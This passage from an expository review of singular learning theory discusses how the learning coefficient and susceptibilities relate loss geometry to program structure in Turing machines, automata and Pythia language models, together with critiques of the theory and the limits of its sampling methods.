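The standard deviations for detectA range from about 1.0 to 3.5, and Clift and colleagues say that accurate values would need much longer sampling runs. The estimates are also on a different scale from the value of 4 above, because the 2021 model did not smooth its probabilities, so its coefficients need halving before any comparison. Even after halving, the strings (at least four symbols long for detectA) and the number of steps differ. The experiments suggest that these problems are far from regular, but they do not show which solution has the most room around it.

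### Reading control flow from the loss

The isolation of error 18 in the Hessian is an example of a general pattern. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two groups and then runs separate code for each. A single misreading in the first group's code cannot affect the result for an input in the second group, because that code never runs on it. The influence functions of the two pieces of code are never both nonzero on the same input, so every Hessian entry that pairs them is zero. Murfet and Troiani call this block of zeros the geometric signature of control flow. The sorting code can affect both groups, so its entries can be nonzero.

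The reverse inference, from a block of zeros to separate pieces of code, is less secure. A block of zeros also appears if the errors in one piece of code are harmless on their own, as 24 errors in detectA⁽⁰⁾ are. Combinations of errors can also link two pieces of code that look separate to second order, for instance when a misreading sends an input down the wrong path.

In a later study, *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse inference on 38,019 small automata, machines that only read and always move right. Each has a start state, two intermediate states, an "accept" state and a "reject" state. The task is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A, and a string of 0s and 1s if it contains a 0. All of the automata answer correctly on the 28 test strings, which have up to three symbols. The noise affects only which state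 comes next.

Snikkers and colleagues use susceptibilities instead of the Hessian. They let one entry of the code vary, average the resulting loss under a distribution that favours low-loss codes, and measure how this average responds when one test string becomes slightly more common. Doing this for every string and entry gives a matrix for each automaton. This matrix can detect effects beyond second order, unlike the Hessian, and they work out a minimal example with an error that the Hessian does not detect.

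In some of the automata, accepted strings pass through one group of states and rejected strings through another. Snikkers and colleagues prove that the block of the matrix pairing accepted strings with the rejecting group's rules then has rank at most 2, as does the block pairing rejected strings with the accepting group's rules. An accepted string never uses the rejecting group's rules, so changing one of them alone doesn't change the string's answer. With no contribution from such changes, every column in the block is a combination of the same two vectors.

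The converse also held in the experiments. An automaton kept the two kinds of string apart exactly when some grouping of its states gave both blocks a rank of at most 2. Within this collection, measuring the loss was therefore enough to recover a fact about the program's internal paths that cannot be determined from its answers. The search was easy because two intermediate states allow only four groupings, and the researchers already knew which parameters belonged to which rule.

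Some automata treat the two alphabets in the same way, so that swapping A with 0 and B with 1, and the intermediate states if necessary, leaves the table of rules unchanged. Snikkers and colleagues also prove that the corresponding swap of rows and columns leaves such an automaton's susceptibility matrix unchanged. The proof does not cover the universal machine in *Programs as Singularities*, because swapping symbols changes the order of the rules, and that machine's noisy behaviour depends on the order. Snikkers and colleagues built a different universal machine that avoids this problem.

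## What the result implies for simplicity and for neural networks

Murfet and Troiani draw a general view of learning from their examples and call it structural Bayesianism. A small change to a parameter is a small change to the algorithm that computes the predictions. The effect of such changes on the output determines the shape of the loss around the algorithm, which in turn determines how much posterior mass gathers there. The posterior can therefore give more weight to one internal structure than another even if both predict equally well. In their words, it favours programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". The word "properly" is too strong, because the posterior gives more weight to programs with many near-perfect neighbours, and an engineer would not necessarily choose such a program.

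They intend the argument to cover neural networks too, where the parameters are the weights of connections between neurons. Its steps do not have the same standing in the two settings:

| Step | Small Turing machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| A small parameter change is a small change to the algorithm | True by construction | True, since the weights take part in the computation |
| The effect on the output fixes the shape of the loss | Proved, with a formula that counts misreadings | True, but without a comparable formula |
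| The shape decides between equally accurate candidates | Proved for large samples | Proved only under conditions that real networks may not meet |
| The shape reveals internal structure | Shown in examples, a hypothesis in general | A hypothesis |

### From misread codes to shifted weights

A weight in a neural network differs from an entry in a noisy code in two ways. The universal machine draws a new sample every time it uses an entry, and the probability of an error cannot be negative. When researchers shift a weight to probe the loss around a network, the weight keeps its new value for the whole run, and the shift can be positive or negative.

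Whether parameters can have opposite signs affects the size of the low-loss region around a solution. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of an excess loss of (u + v)². Two weights can cancel, so the low-loss region is a strip along the line u = −v. Its area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. The same expression gave λ = 1 for error probabilities, which cannot cancel. The lack of cancellation ruled out trade-offs between rules in detectA⁽⁰⁾, but similar trade-offs between weights could enlarge a network's low-loss region.

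Repetition also works differently in a neural network than in a noisy program. Majority voting protects a noisy program because the errors in separate reads are independent. A shifted weight would be wrong in the same way at every use, so a vote helps a network only if the copies have separate weights. Networks do contain this kind of redundancy. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, and found that the eight attention heads in its first layer, which move information between positions in the text, can compensate for one another. Removing all eight does far more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

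The Turing machine results give a general reason to expect a link between structure and geometry, but they do not provide rules that researchers can apply to a network's weights. Researchers have to work out the details by studying networks themselves.

### Short programs and programs with room

The local learning coefficient λ measures a different kind of simplicity from program length, the measure learning theorists often use. The toy program that reads a bit three times and votes has a lower λ than the one that reads it twice, even though it does more computation. The two measures overlap, since an entry that a program never uses adds nothing to λ and a shorter program could leave it out.

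Joar Skalse disputed the link between λ and simplicity in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), about a year and a half before *Programs as Singularities* appeared. Skalse described a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to four. Several polynomials fit a single data point, and Skalse argued that a complicated one has a lower λ than a simpler one because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged. The learner would therefore favour the complicated polynomial and generalise badly, even though the theory applies to this learner. Skalse concluded that generalisation depends on the prior and on how parameters map to functions, and that singular learning theory explains little about either.

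In the comments, Murfet accepted that such models exist. He described Kolmogorov complexity as the information needed to specify a machine, and λ as the information needed, per sample, to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model. Because λ depends on the model, it need not match anyone's prior idea of a simple function. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, but did not explain why neural networks generalise on natural data. Skalse replied that the criticism was exactly that the theory leaves this unexplained.

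Skalse's own explanation is that randomly chosen weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, answered that this too is a theory of learning in singular models, and that nothing prevents researchers from relating it to λ.

Murfet's defence fits the later paper, where λ also depends on the universal machine and the noise model. But if λ is simplicity relative to a model, we can't infer how a network will behave on new data from a preference for low λ until someone has shown what low λ means in that kind of network.

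### A bound on Solomonoff's code length

In Troiani and Murfet's September 2026 paper, λ appears in a theorem about programs and their lengths. Ray Solomonoff's distribution M assigns each string the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits as its program, prints output beginning with that string. A program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count most. The negative logarithm of M is a code length, which is small for strings that short programs can produce.

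The theorem concerns computable Bayesian models, meaning those whose probabilities and prior a program can calculate. The probabilities must also stay above a fixed positive floor and change at a bounded rate as the parameters change. Under Watanabe's conditions, n independent examples Xⁿ from the true distribution satisfy

−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where w₀ is a best parameter, and λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the whole model. The right-hand side is the free energy formula.

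The difficulty in the proof is that M adds up discrete programs, while λ comes from a volume in a continuous space. A program written for one sample size would not do either, because its length could grow with n. Troiani and Murfet build a single machine that serves every n:

1. It starts with the whole parameter space as one cell.
2. Before printing example number t, it divides the current cell into smaller ones and picks one at random, in proportion to its prior probability. It repeats this until the log-probability of any example varies by at most 1/t² between the cell's centre and any other point in it.
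3. It prints an example drawn from the model at the centre of the current cell, then moves on to the next example.

The machine in effect draws a random parameter from the prior and computes more of the parameter's digits as it goes. The rounding errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64, however many examples the machine prints. Its probability of printing a given dataset is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of Zₙ, the rescaling constant in Bayes' rule. Watanabe's formula gives the size of Zₙ. Since M includes this machine among its programs, the probability M assigns to the dataset can be smaller than the machine's only by a constant factor that depends on the machine's length.

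The result is only an upper bound, because M also includes every other program, and some of them give shorter codes. If a program can calculate w₀ exactly, then a program that contains w₀ and prints examples from it has a fixed length, so the code length is at most nLₙ(w₀) plus a constant, with no λ log n term. Turing machine codes are parameters of this kind. Naming one of the 34 million codes in the detectA example takes about 25 bits, or 17.3 nats. With λ = 4, the term λ log n passes 17.3 at about 76 examples. Other constants would change that figure, but beyond some sample size, naming the program exactly adds less to the code length than λ log n does. The theorem therefore does not show that Solomonoff's distribution gives more weight to programs with low λ.

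### Compressing language models

Troiani and Murfet took the idea for their machine from a two-part code, which first describes a probability distribution and then sends the data encoded with it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a code can exceed the ideal length by only λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. The code divides the model into a grid about as fine as n examples can justify, and gives short codewords to the grid points with the most parameter volume around them.

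They then tested whether λ predicts how far a real network can be compressed. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to a small set of values, and found the smallest set that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. The true λ of such a network is unknown, so they estimated it by sampling parameters near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and multiplying the average rise in loss by a factor that depends on the sampling temperature. Across a large range of training checkpoints, the estimate rose linearly with the compressed size (R² = 0.98), though the fits leave out some of the checkpoints.

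This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. The estimates rise with training time along every curve, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate well, whatever the reason. The tolerance is also coarse, since an increase of 0.5 in loss multiplies perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by about 1.65. The theory applies to very small tolerances, and at 0.5 its leading term allows at most half a bit per parameter. The experiment does support the modest claim that the estimates track how much damage a network's weights can take. The main limitations Urdshals and colleagues list are sensitivity to sampling settings and a likely gap between estimated and true λ.

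### Looking for known structure in language models

Early work tracked the estimated λ through training. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), published in 2025 under a new title, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of small transformer, one on text and one on linear regression problems. According to Carroll, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt emerged in discrete stages, which the researchers could find by probing the local geometry of the loss. The changes in geometry coincided with changes in behaviour and internal structure, but it took other methods to establish what had formed at each stage.

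A refined version of the coefficient varies the weights of one component and holds the rest fixed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used it in 2024 to separate attention heads by role in models whose mechanisms researchers already knew, so here the geometry recovered known structure. It also led them to a new circuit, the multigram circuit, which Hoogland discussed with Filan (2024) in episode *38.2* of the podcast AXRP.

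Susceptibilities, which Snikkers and colleagues applied to small automata, replace the single number with a matrix. In a network, a component such as an attention head takes the place of an entry in the code. A standard argument from statistical physics lets researchers write the response to a change in the data as a covariance, which they can estimate without retraining the network. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, and the matrix separated known functional modules. They say the method's main limitation is the quality of the sampling.

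Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters. Of these, 50.8% matched features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activity into interpretable parts. The clusters stayed coherent when the researchers measured susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Because neither method provides ground truth, the matches show only that the two methods agree on those clusters.

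*Patterning* uses the measurements to change what a network learns. Reweighting the training data along one direction of the susceptibility matrix sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In a separate task with nested parentheses, the choice of data steered training towards one of two algorithms with different learning coefficients. Controlling what a network learns is better evidence than a correlation, but it does not show that the geometry describes how either algorithm works. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same approach to removing biases from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

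The most demanding test comes from outside Timaeus. Ji and colleagues first identified, without using geometry, a circuit in Pythia-1B that predicts the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. By removing and altering components, they assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks. When they deleted the signal that records which brackets are open, accuracy on held-out strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random signals of the same size left accuracy near 60%.

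They then measured the loss around all 144 components at 154 training checkpoints, and compared changes in the geometry around each component with changes in the effect of removing it. The table gives median rank correlations between these two kinds of change from one checkpoint to the next. The last column replaces each component's own effect with the median effect across the model.

| Measure | Component's own effect | Model-wide effect |
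|---|---|---|
| Total curvature of the loss in the component's weights | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions, the closest to λ | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature correlates with a component's importance mostly because both follow a trend across the whole model. Sensitivity to scaling is specific to the component, but scaling an output slightly is a mild version of removing it, so a close match with importance is unsurprising. The count of constrained directions is also specific to the component, but its correlation with importance was only 0.09 inside the circuit, where the mechanism is known, compared with 0.47 outside it.

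At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by an estimate of λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. In this model, geometry gives some information about which components matter for a task, but much less about what they do.

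### Sampling, training and the limits of λ

A single number such as λ cannot identify an algorithm, since the two detectA machines work differently but both have λ = 4. Susceptibilities partly answer this objection because they form a matrix, which can hold far more information, and in small automata this was enough to recover separate paths. But measuring them still depends on good samples. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the usual sampler, which follows the gradient of the loss with added noise, has no theoretical guarantee of convergence.

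Ji and colleagues found that, under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss hardly influenced the samples. They therefore used other methods, which showed that ordinary curvature accounts for almost all of the estimate near the trained weights. In one comparison, the correction beyond curvature was 0.032% of the estimate. In detectA⁽⁰⁾, by contrast, curvature only narrowed λ to between 3 and 9, and finding its value required looking at combinations of errors. The estimate for Pythia-1B also kept growing as they counted gentler slopes, whereas a well-defined λ would make it level off.

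Dmitry Vaintrob had raised a theoretical version of this concern in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Vaintrob argues that Watanabe's formula holds when the number of parameters stays fixed and the data grow without limit, whereas real networks have so many parameters that they may never reach that regime. Exact degeneracy is also fragile, because a tiny imperfection in the loss can remove it. One example is a weight matrix whose singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) shrink gradually and never reach zero. Treating the small ones as zero does not give even an approximately correct free energy. Vaintrob still values the experiments, including those on susceptibilities, but interprets them as statistical physics that does not need singularities. The objection does not affect the Turing machine theorems, since a correct program there has exactly zero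 error and the space has a fixed, small dimension, but it weakens the case for using them to explain measurements on large networks.

Bayesian learning also differs from gradient descent. Skalse, otherwise a critic, does not consider the difference serious, because experiments suggest that gradient descent finds solutions about as often as random sampling would. Another commenter on Skalse's post thought it mattered more than many people realise, and cited networks that memorise modular addition when a general solution is available. *Patterning* assumes in a footnote that training finds the solutions the posterior favours. Its success in steering training suggests that the assumption holds well enough in those experiments. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a related limit. Susceptibilities describe samples around the current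 weights, so what a network does when training continues has to be measured separately.

Almost none of this debate concerns *Programs as Singularities*, and there is little independent discussion of the paper. The closest follow-up, the study of small automata, is by Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues. Murfet and Troiani thank both Snikkers and Salazar for taking part in their lectures on this material.
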